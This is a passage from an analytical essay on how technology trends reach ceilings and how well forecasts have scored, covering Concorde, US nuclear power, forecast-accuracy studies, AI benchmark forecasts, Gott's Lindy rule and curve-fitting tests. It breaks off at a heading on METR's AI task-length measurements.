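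The ban removed much of the expected market, but it can't explain why so few airlines wanted Concorde for Atlantic flights. FlightGlobal also blames the oil crises, which made an aircraft that burned so much fuel harder to sell. But Congress ended the American programme in 1971, and the airline Pan American gave up its options on six Concordes in January 1973, nine months before oil prices jumped.

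Few people would pay enough for the time saved. A passenger who values an hour at $50 would pay up to $175 extra to fly at Mach 2 instead of Mach 0.85, and only another $33 to fly at Mach 2.7. British Airways and Air France found enough people who valued their time much more than that to fill a few aircraft, but not hundreds.

Boeing tested the demand for speed again in 2001 with the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would have flown at Mach 0.98 without making a sonic boom. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped the project in 2002 and developed the slower, more economical 787 instead.

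### Nuclear capacity in the United States

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept raising its forecasts in the 1960s. In 1962 it projected 40 GW of capacity by 1980. By May 1967 its most likely figure for 1980 was 150 GW, according to *Resources*, which noted that the high end of each forecast had tended to become the low end of the next. The country had about 52 GW in 1980, much closer to the 1962 projection than to the 1967 one.

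The forecasts for 2000 were worse. The United States actually had about 98 GW of nuclear capacity that year. The 1972 figures come from *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 government article by Gielecki and Hewlett. The next two come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the last comes from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

| Forecast | Capacity expected in 2000, GW | Multiple of actual capacity |
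|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825 to 1,500 | 8 to 15 |
| AEC, 1974, low case | 850 | 9 |
| AEC's successor agency, 1975, low case | 625 | 6 |
| Government expectations, early 1979 | 340 | 3.5 |

Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973. At that pace, they would have ordered about 800 by 2000, or roughly 800 GW at one gigawatt each. Even the lowest forecast of 1972 therefore required that pace to last another 27 years, with hardly any cancellations. Utilities placed the last order of that era in 1978, and none completed a reactor ordered after 1973 until 2023.

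Slower growth in demand explains much of the gap. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year. If that had continued from 1972 to 2000, generation would have multiplied by 6.6, but it multiplied by only about 2.2. Existing power stations kept running, so the reduction fell on new ones, and the country needed only about a fifth as much new capacity. Dividing the AEC's 1972 range by five gives 165 to 300 GW. The actual 98 GW was lower by a further factor of two or three, which leaves a large role for cost and regulation. (The causes also overlap, because expensive reactors raised electricity prices and so reduced demand.)

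Reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimates. Critics of regulation argue that costs rose because officials changed safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest for longer. Others blame the utilities and manufacturers, who moved to much larger designs before they had experience with smaller ones and often managed construction badly.

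The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to stricter rules, but it can't have caused the collapse in orders, which had already happened. Costs also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power, so American regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Which signs people recognised at the time

Some experts saw before the American supersonic programme began that extra speed would cost too much. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates President Kennedy used in his 1963 proposal, had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for it. Kennedy warned Congress about unsolved technical problems, poor economics and public anger over the sonic boom, and the programme ran into all three. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), the estimated price of each aircraft rose from $10-15 million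 in 1963 to $37 million by the time construction contracts were signed.

Airlines reserved 122 places in the queue for the American aircraft, which made buyers' indifference harder to see. They took 112 places when the deposit was a refundable $200,000, about 0.5% of the aircraft's later price. From June 1967 a place cost $750,000, which the airline could lose, and airlines took only ten more. They had some interest, since the American ones also put $51 million at risk when the FAA asked them to. But Bugos judges that, left to themselves, airlines would probably have waited at least 10 to 15 years. When public money ended, the programme's supporters could not find enough private investors to continue it.

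Air forces had paid for most earlier advances in speed, but by the early 1960s they were losing interest in going faster. The Kennedy administration had cancelled the B-70, a Mach 3 bomber, and the Air Force was relying more on missiles. In 1960 a congressional committee recognised that the aircraft industry could not afford a supersonic airliner by itself, and took this as a reason for the government to pay. The industry's inability to afford the airliner was also evidence that no ordinary customer would pay for it.

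Officials often continued even after they recognised the signs. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews, and *The Supersonic Transport* describes both as highly unfavourable. The outside experts recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it to keep America's lead in aviation, the same reason Kennedy had given. His administration also tried to keep the reviews confidential, so outsiders judging the forecasts had less evidence than the government.

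Forecasters had little chance to see nuclear power's rising costs early. Gielecki and Hewlett explain that manufacturers had agreed to sell several early plants at fixed prices and then absorbed large unexpected costs, so the prices utilities paid were misleading. By 1970, complete cost figures existed for only five large plants. Falling demand was much easier to see. Utilities ordered only a handful of reactors from 1975 to 1978, yet in early 1979 the government's forecast of capacity in 2000 was still three and a half times the actual figure.

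## How technology forecasts have scored, and how long trends last

Official projections for solar power were far too low, and sales forecasts for supersonic airliners were far too high. People still discuss both cases because the errors were so large. They therefore don't show how often forecasters make such errors. Measuring that requires a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. To find it, researchers have to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then score them all.

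### Lists of famous mistakes

Quartz, a business news site, has a typical list of predictions that went badly wrong, including the claim that there was a world market for five computers, a record company's decision to turn down the Beatles, and Lord Kelvin's view that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible.

A list of failed predictions of technological limits gives no information about how often such predictions fail. If experts had predicted 1,000 limits and 900 had held, a writer could still list twenty of the hundred failures. The list could look the same if only ten had held. Correct predictions also tend to be too dull to list, such as a 1939 prediction that propeller aircraft were close to their top speed.

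Besides the solar projections, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* includes the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates in its list of premature S-curves. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but it continued at the same pace. These examples show that the same forecasters can make this error year after year. However, the essay lists them because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often a predicted slowdown arrives on time.

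One could also list forecasts that were too optimistic. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, filled his book *Megamistakes* with technologies that forecasters expected to succeed but that failed. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, only about 20% of such forecasts proved accurate.

Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho later studied predictions about the future of computers published up to 1964. According to the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, they concluded that experts failed to see the potential of computers only before 1950. Expectations then soared, and sales happened to soar too. Companies' own plans may have been more cautious than the published predictions, since IBM's forecast for its 650 computer was 40 times too low. Still, the five-computers saying poorly represents what most people were predicting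 by the 1950s.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people also argue about long-range forecasting itself by listing a few examples, choosing successes if they think it works and failures if they don't. Muehlhauser was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much it could trust such forecasts.

### Studies that scored whole sets of forecasts

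In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. Predictions that had come true received a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the innovation had not happened yet, and a 4 or 5 meant the prediction was wrong or made no sense.

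A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

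Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each item on the main list a probability above 83%, which makes 45% a very poor result. But every item was a prediction that something new would appear, so the only possible error was to expect too much. Such a list can't show how often people set a technology's limit too low.

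Forecasts that name a year can be scored more strictly. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 of them. A forecast succeeded if its predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

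Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten or more years, drawn from 16 documents. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins found 761 that were specific enough to score but could establish the outcomes of only 435.

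In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Their sources ranged from official studies to a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, giving partial credit if the technology could do only some of what the forecaster expected.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
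|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Those up to 10 years ahead, from about 300 in all | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Those 11 or more years ahead, from the same 300 | The same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, all 10 or more years ahead | The same | 35% |
| Mullins | The 128 of these about technology | The same | 37% |
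| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

The scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, at any time up to 2020, any developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1995 for 2020 would have failed if the technology had arrived in 2005. The forecasts did well even though Kott and Perconti made the test harder by removing conditions, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".

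Accuracy may not keep falling as forecasts reach further ahead. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years, but Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% from 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The permitted error grows with the forecast period, so a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

The studies agree much more about which subjects are easier to forecast. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why. Albright explains that by 1967 computing already had a long record of rising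 capability and falling cost, so forecasters could extend a trend. Extending trends worked well for most of the period these studies cover, but such trends can stop, as the rise in processor clock speeds did.

Trend extension was also the highest-scoring method in Mullins's study, at 48%, while expert opinion scored 16%. However, all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report. The trend forecasts came from three documents, whose scores ranged from 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture to 68% for a NASA study. With so few documents, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than from the subject or the forecasters' skill.

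Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. The date matters greatly in saturation forecasts, since almost everyone agrees that growth will end at some point. In both that study and Mullins's, predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no general correction for them.

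### Why nobody knows how often predicted ceilings fail

None of these studies counted predictions of a ceiling separately, and no other study seems to have measured how often such predictions fail. Mullins sorted forecasts by method, time frame, subject, type of publication, place of origin and the region they were about. She had a rule for scoring predictions that something would stay the same, but no category for predictions of a limit.

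Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study scored only technologies that people had predicted, and left out those that arrived without anyone predicting them. They consider failing to predict a technology just as serious. Setting a ceiling too low is a similar error, because the forecaster rules out a level of sales or performance that is later reached.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides the closest evidence on forecasts of limits. It compares predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change did about as well as predictions of change, which counts against the idea that people who expect little change are usually wrong. But the result applies only loosely to forecasts of limits, because predicting that homes will go on using coal is different from predicting that steam engines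 will stop improving.

Wise also found that expertise in the subject made no difference, and that general technical knowledge helped only slightly if at all. Accuracy varied widely between fields, from 18% for housing technology to 78% in the best field, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. The housing figure comes from only 22 forecasts, four of which were right.

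Scoring predicted ceilings is possible, but Muehlhauser's review shows that it would take a lot of work. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 put "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them.

Even a clear score can be hard to interpret. A forecaster who gets half their predictions right is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but badly calibrated if they were 90% confident, and most forecasters gave no probabilities. A high score may also mean only that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser wanted to compare old forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend, but could rarely do so, and he was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used for comparison.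 Hardly any organisers of famous forecasting exercises checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard to be accurate.

### Scored forecasts of AI capability

Forecasts of AI benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, avoid several of these problems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. He published the outcomes in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

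| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | Recognising images changed to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks and overestimated it on the fourth. Their worst error was on MATH, where the best score in 2021 had been about 7%. They expected it to nearly double within the year, but it rose sevenfold to about 50%, a score they had not expected until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly fast. The maximum score on any such test is 100%, so the forecasters were wrong only about how fast scores would rise.

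The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due. By then, AI systems had done better than most participants expected on four mathematics and language tests. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of the four tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

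The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost more than they had forecast, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured less.

In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on a newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. The pattern is consistent, but it covers only five years and a small number of tests. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's set and the 2022 tournament, so the two results are not independent. They are good evidence that forecasters recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but they provide little evidence about how often a predicted ceiling fails.

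### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

A forecaster who has no base rate and doesn't understand what causes a trend might use the trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for this in *Nature* in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit. People often call the idea Lindy's law, after a New York restaurant where comedians used to discuss how long one another's careers would last.

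Suppose a trend is *age* years old and will end after a total of T years. If the observer arrives at a random moment in its life, then the fraction that has already passed, age/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within x more years if T is less than age + x, which means that the fraction already passed is more than age/(age + x). The probability of that is 1 − age/(age + x), so

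P(ends within x more years) = x / (age + x)

Under Gott's formula, the median remaining life equals the present age. For the eight-year-old Berlin Wall, the formula gives a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall fell after 20. Gott's supporters often mention this success, but a single remembered case is weak evidence, whether it is a success or a failure.

The median remaining life under this rule equals the trend's current age, but the mean is infinite. To calculate the mean, we add up the probability that the trend is still going at each future moment, which is age/(age + x) after x more years. Over the next X years, the total is age × ln(1 + X/age). For a ten-year-old trend, the first 100 years contribute 24 years to the mean, the first 1,000 contribute 46, and the first 10,000 contribute 69. Each tenfold extension adds about 23 years, so the total grows without limit.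 *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* states the rule as a process continuing "on average" about as long as it already has, which is true only of the median.

The essay illustrates the rule with a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 880 million. These estimates seem sensible for a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. But if the geyser usually erupts every 90 minutes and last did so 80 minutes ago, the formula gives a median wait of another 80 minutes, while anyone who knows the usual interval expects to wait about ten.

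### Caves's objections

The physicist Carlton Caves made this kind of objection in 2000 and again in 2008, arguing that observing a trend at a random moment is not enough to justify the rule. Every fraction of the trend's life is equally likely to have passed only before the observer learns its age. Afterwards, the observer has to combine that age with whatever they know about how long such trends last. The rule gives the right answer only if they have no idea even of the rough time scale, so that a total life of one to two years seems as likely as one of 100 to 200 years.

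People usually know more than Gott's formula takes into account. The formula gives a 50-year-old person one chance in three of living to 150. Caves chose the six dogs older than ten from a list of 24, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined because Caves had picked old dogs. That is a fair objection to those six bets, but it also limits the formula's use in forecasting, because forecasters rarely choose trends at random either. They tend to study a trend when it has become spectacular or has just begun to slow. Gott warned against using his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage would last, since the guests have come at a special moment.

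The formula also gives older trends a lower chance of ending soon. It gives a ten-year-old trend a 9% chance of ending in the next year, and a 50-year-old trend a 2% chance. This makes sense if a trend's survival shows that it has a robust cause. It makes much less sense for growth towards a ceiling, because each year brings the quantity closer to the ceiling.

Aircraft speed shows the problem. By 1959 the record had doubled every decade for 50 years, so the formula gave an even chance that it would keep doubling until 2009. That would have required an aircraft to fly at about 78,000 km/h, nearly twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. An engineer in 1959 could have ruled that out without knowing anything about airline economics.

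The result also depends on the start date we choose for the trend. The airspeed record last rose in 1976. In 1959, the formula would have given a 25% chance that the record would stop rising by 1976 if we count from 1909, and a 46% chance if we count from 1939, when the first jet flew. For AI, the essay's 22% chance that the trend ends within two years becomes 18% if the trend began in 2017 instead of 2019. To choose a start date, a forecaster has to decide which changes began a new trend and which continued the old one, and that requires some understanding of what was causing the growth.

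## Tests for judging whether a trend is near its ceiling

A trend's age gives only a rough estimate of how long it will last. To do better, a forecaster has to find out what is growing and what might stop it. The table lists eight tests in the order to try them, because the early ones take little work and sometimes make it unnecessary to fit a curve.

| Test | Suggests a ceiling is near | Suggests it is not |
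|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the quantity and its unit | Growth has slowed in the unit that matters for the decision | Growth has slowed only in another unit |
| 2. Ask whether the measure has a maximum | The level is close to the maximum | The measure has no maximum, or the level is far below it |
| 3. Look for a ceiling outside the series | A physical constant or a count of possible users puts it within a doubling or two | The bound is many doublings away, or depends on current practice |
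| 4. Plot relative growth rate against level | The points follow a line that soon reaches zero | The points are level |
| 5. Compare models on held-out data | Models with a low ceiling forecast better from several dates | Models with a high ceiling or none forecast better |
| 6. Examine the inputs | Growth needs more money or material than anyone can supply for long | Suppliers can keep up for the whole forecast period |
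| 7. Look for a successor | Nobody has one that works | One already works, even if it is still worse or dearer |
| 8. Fall back on a base rate | The trend is young compared with the forecast period | The trend is much older than the forecast period |

### Units, maximums and outside limits

Whether a trend is near its ceiling can depend on what is counted. If every new car sold were electric, sales of electric cars could grow no faster than car sales as a whole, but most cars on the road might still burn petrol. A battery manufacturer supplying new cars would therefore see saturation years before an oil company selling petrol for cars already on the road.

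A percentage has to flatten as it approaches 100, even if the technology behind it is still improving quickly. A machine whose reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but fails a tenth as often. A forecaster can avoid this problem by plotting the failure rate, or the ratio of successes to failures. If that ratio is still growing at a steady rate, only the percentage is near its limit.

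An outside limit is useful once the forecaster converts it into time. A quantity that doubles every two years can keep growing at that rate for at most six years if the limit is eight times the present level, and for about twenty years if it is a thousand times. The limit also has to be real, unlike the one engineers announced for optical lithography in 1977, which depended on the lenses and materials of the day.

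### Electric cars: a known ceiling

Jung, Schröder and Timme (2023), in *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars*, had no need to estimate a ceiling, because electric cars can't outnumber all cars. They fixed L at the size of the world's car fleet, about 1.18 billion, and assumed it would stay constant. At the start of 2022 about 11 million of those cars were battery electric, or 0.9%. (They give the share as 1.4%, which may include plug-in hybrids.)

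Jung and colleagues fitted three models to data from 2011 to 2022 and calculated when half of all cars would be electric. The exponential curve gave 2029, the logistic curve 2030 and the Bass model 2032. The dates are close because the number of electric cars was doubling about every 15 months, so even a twofold error in the level would move the date by little more than a year. They concluded that the date hardly depends on the choice of model.

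However, in all three models, rapid early growth continues until electric cars are a large part of the fleet. At its midpoint, the logistic curve adds about 165 million electric cars a year, and the Bass curve about 139 million. Carmakers sell only about 80 million cars of any kind a year. Even if every car sold from the start of 2022 had been electric and none had been scrapped, half the fleet would not have been electric until early 2029. The Bass date would require about three-quarters of all cars sold over nearly ten years to be electric.

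The International Energy Agency projected a 15% share for 2030, about half the 31% that the Bass model gives. The agency's solar projections were far too low, but this projection is much easier to reconcile with the number of cars people buy. Jung and colleagues had the right ceiling for the fleet, but they also needed a ceiling on yearly sales.

### Plotting growth rate against level

A logistic curve's relative growth rate, plotted against its level, is a straight line that starts at k and reaches zero at the ceiling, L. With yearly data, a forecaster plots the natural logarithm of the ratio of next year's level to this year's against the average of the two levels. Exponential growth gives a horizontal line.

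Suppose k is 0.5 a year, the ceiling is 100, and each measured growth rate may be off by up to 0.025. The last column gives the range of ceilings a forecaster could infer from each point combined with the point at level 5.

| Level | Relative growth rate | Possible ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.475 | |
| 10 | 0.45 | 38 to no ceiling |
| 20 | 0.40 | 65 to 275 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 83 to 131 |

The lowest ceiling in each row comes from the steepest downward line the errors allow. For levels 5 and 10, that line falls from 0.50 to 0.425, or 0.015 per unit of level, so it reaches zero at 38. If the errors go the other way, the rates are 0.45 and 0.475, so the line rises and there is no ceiling.

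The early points don't determine the ceiling, which is the identifiability problem that Pearl and Reed faced with the American census. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) list three remedies in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*: more data, better data and outside knowledge. In this example, the points at 5 and 10 would give about as narrow a range as those at 5 and 40 if the errors were a ninth as large. If the errors are random, that would take about 80 independent measurements of each rate. Or the forecaster could wait 3.6 years for the level to rise from 10 to 40. But *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that a fit becomes less useful for forecasting as it becomes more certain, because by then most of the development has happened.

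The plot can also show that a trend doesn't follow a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls steeply at first and then more gently as the level rises. For example, a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 0.475 at level 5 has a rate of 0.365 at level 10 and 0.145 at level 40. A straight line through the first two points puts the ceiling at 27, and a line through the first and last points puts it at 55. When the estimated ceiling keeps rising like this, the forecaster should plot the growth rate against the logarithm of the level, which turns a Gompertz curve into a straight line.

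### A claim that early data are enough

Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska (2014), in *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications*, argue that a forecaster can find the ceiling long before the midpoint. On a logistic curve, the yearly gain increases fastest when the level is 21.1% of the ceiling, so they find when this happens and divide the level at that point by 0.211.

The mathematics is correct, and two of their results look impressive. In Germany, the gain in mobile phone subscriptions increased fastest around 1999, when there were 0.28 subscriptions per person. This gives a ceiling of 1.33, and the country had reached 1.30 by 2013. They also estimated a ceiling of about 478,000 for loyalty cards issued by a Polish chain of shops, using ten weeks of data. Their published weekly figures add up to about 464,000 cards by the end of November 2013, when customers were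 taking out fewer than 1,300 new cards a week.

The German result is less convincing when we look at the years between. A logistic curve with that ceiling, drawn through the 1999 and 2000 figures, reaches 1.26 subscriptions per person in 2003, but the actual figure was 0.77. The estimate also depends heavily on which year is taken as the peak. Placing the peak a year earlier, at 0.17 subscriptions per person, would have given a ceiling of 0.81, and placing it a year later would have given 2.75. For Slovakia the peak was unclear, and the estimates ranged from 0.57 to 1.89.

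The loyalty card estimate depended on a small bump in noisy data. The weekly number of new cards was falling in six of the eight weeks for which Rządkowski and colleagues could calculate the change, which on a logistic curve happens only after the midpoint. They based their estimate on the first peak in that change. Adding one more week of data reveals a peak nearly three times as large, and dividing the level at that peak by 0.211 gives a ceiling of about 615,000.

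The figure of 21.1% also holds only for a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, the gains increase fastest at about 7% of the ceiling, so the method would put the ceiling at roughly a third of its true value. Early data are enough only if the forecaster already knows the shape of the curve and the data contain very little noise. Rządkowski and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others.

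### Testing models on data they have not seen

Forecasters often choose the model that best fits past data, but fit is a poor guide because models that fit about equally well can produce very different forecasts. Adding a parameter to a model also never makes its best fit worse, even if the parameter only fits random errors.

In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster hides the most recent data, fits each model to the rest and checks which one best predicts the hidden part. One cut-off date may favour a model by luck, so the forecaster should repeat the test from several dates. The hidden period should also be about as long as the forecast needed. Pearl and Reed's population curve would have passed such a test for thirty years before it failed.

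Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, examined 29 models that other researchers had recommended. They generated artificial data from known processes, then tried to identify the model behind each series. According to the passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Meade and Islam found that a series contains too little evidence to identify its model, and that measures of fit alone are an inadequate guide. They could more easily identify a class of plausible models, grouped by when the inflection point comes, than the single best model.

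A model's fit to past data can mislead about the ceiling, as the electric car models show. In the global data, the exponential curve accounted for 79% of the variation, the logistic curve for 80%, and the Bass model for 99%. But the logistic and Bass models had the same fixed ceiling, so the Bass model's better fit is no evidence about the ceiling. The improvement came from the early years, because the Bass model allows for people who buy without waiting for others to do so.

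In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) conclude that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that short-term forecasts are a good indicator of whether a model is appropriate. Short-term forecasts can expose a bad model, but they are much less useful for choosing between estimates of the ceiling, because two products with very different market potentials can have almost the same sales for years.

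If several models remain, the forecaster can average their forecasts. Meade and Islam found in 1998 that such combinations tended to do better than the individual models. Petropoulos and colleagues say that combining helps most when the methods differ enough that their errors are uncorrelated. Averaging the three dates for electric cars would therefore have helped little, because all three models ignored the limit on yearly car sales.

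### Raw values or logarithms

Forecasters usually fit a curve by minimizing the sum of squared errors. If the errors are in raw units, the largest and latest values dominate the fit. If they are in logarithms, a 10% error counts the same at a level of 1 as at 1,000.

Suppose the level is 1, 4 and 8 in three successive years, the forecaster predicts the level in the fourth year, and the actual level is 16.

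| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual level | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Logistic curve | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Exponential fitted to raw values | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Exponential fitted to logarithms | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 25.4 |

The logistic curve fits the first three years perfectly, but its ceiling is 10, which the quantity passes a year later. The exponential curve is more accurate than the logistic if the forecaster fits raw values, with an error of 2.6 against 6.4, but less accurate if the forecaster fits logarithms, which raises its error to 9.4.

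Which forecast is better also depends on the scoring rule. The exponential fitted to logarithms is too high by a factor of 1.59 and the logistic curve is too low by a factor of 1.67, so scoring by ratio favors the exponential.

Whether to fit raw values or logarithms depends on the errors in the data. If the errors are about the same size at every level, as with a scale that is always accurate to a kilogram, Sharp and colleagues call the noise additive, and raw values are appropriate. If they grow in proportion to the level, the noise is multiplicative and logarithms are better. Proportional errors are usually more realistic for technologies that grow a thousandfold or more, as many do. The choice of scoring rule depends on the decision. A factory owner who pays for each unit of unused capacity cares about the absolute error, while someone who only needs the right order of magnitude cares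 about the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. The forecaster should make both choices before seeing which model scores better.

### Inputs, successors and the fallback

The growth-rate plot and the out-of-sample test can both miss a limit that has not yet begun to slow growth. Suppose a product's performance rises with the square root of the money spent on developing it, and a company doubles its spending every year. Performance then doubles every two years. If the company starts with $1 million and can't afford more than $1 billion, it will reach that limit after ten years, when performance is about 32 times as high. Until then, a chart of performance alone shows no sign of the limit. A forecaster also needs to know how fast spending has been growing, how much each extra dollar still adds, and who would pay for the next few doublings.

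A working successor, such as the jet in 1939, is evidence that the service can keep growing after one method reaches its limit. However, it does not show when this will happen, and some successors work in the laboratory but are too slow for mass production, as electron beams were for printing chips.

If these tests are inconclusive, the forecaster can use the trend's age to estimate how long it will last. Sandberg and colleagues consider twice the present level a reasonable guess for the ceiling, which is based on a similar rule. If the present level is y, the rule gives a probability of y/x that the ceiling is above any higher level x, so the median is twice the present level. For example, if the present level is 10, there is a 20% chance that the ceiling is above 50.

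They also point out that the rule treats the present level as equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the ceiling, but a quantity following an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top. It is therefore least likely to be near the halfway point, where the median puts it. Any real evidence about the ceiling should replace this rule.

### Whether the ceiling is above the level that matters

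Few decisions depend on the exact ceiling. A company that needs to sell 50 units a year to justify a factory only has to know whether demand will reach that level, and roughly when.

Suppose demand is now 10 and growing at a rate of 0.45 a year. The company can build a small factory, which is profitable if demand reaches 50, or a large one, which is profitable if demand reaches 150. The forecaster uses the tests to choose several possible ceilings and judge how likely each one is. The probabilities below are invented, and the times come from logistic curves that match the present level and growth rate.

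| Ceiling | Probability | Years to reach 50 | Years to reach 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | Never | Never |
| 100 | 35% | 4.4 | Never |
| 250 | 25% | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 3.6 | 6.3 |

Demand has an 80% chance of reaching 50 and a 45% chance of reaching 150. If it reaches 50, it will get there in about four years whether the ceiling is 100 or 1,000, so the company can decide whether to build the small factory without knowing which ceiling is right.

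A single estimate of the ceiling would mislead the company about the large factory. If it used the probability-weighted average of the four ceilings, about 306, it would expect demand to pass 150 easily, though demand probably won't pass 150. The median is 100, so a company relying on that would conclude that demand can't reach 150 at all.

The forecaster can revise the probabilities as new data arrive. Suppose demand reaches 20 and its measured growth rate is 0.42, with a typical error of 0.025. The four curves predicted rates of 0.30, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 at that level. Bayes' rule multiplies each ceiling's probability by the likelihood of the new measurement if that ceiling were correct, then scales the results to add up to 100%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of the ceiling of 40 drops below 1%, and the other three become 42%, 38% and 20%. The chance of reaching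 150 rises from 45% to 58%.

Whether that probability is high enough to justify building the large factory depends on how much the factory would earn if demand reaches 150 and how much it would lose if demand doesn't. At a probability of 45%, the profit would have to be more than about 1.2 times the loss. At 58%, a profit of about three-quarters of the loss would be enough.

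## AI task length: exponential and logistic fits to the same data

A widely quoted chart from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, shows the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR described the growth as exponential. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the same data and argued that growth might soon level off. Within weeks, METR reported a model that could complete tasks more than three times as long as the logistic curve's apparent ceiling. But by then METR had too few tasks that were hard for the best models, so the chart could no longer show whether growth had begun to slow.

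### How METR measures task length

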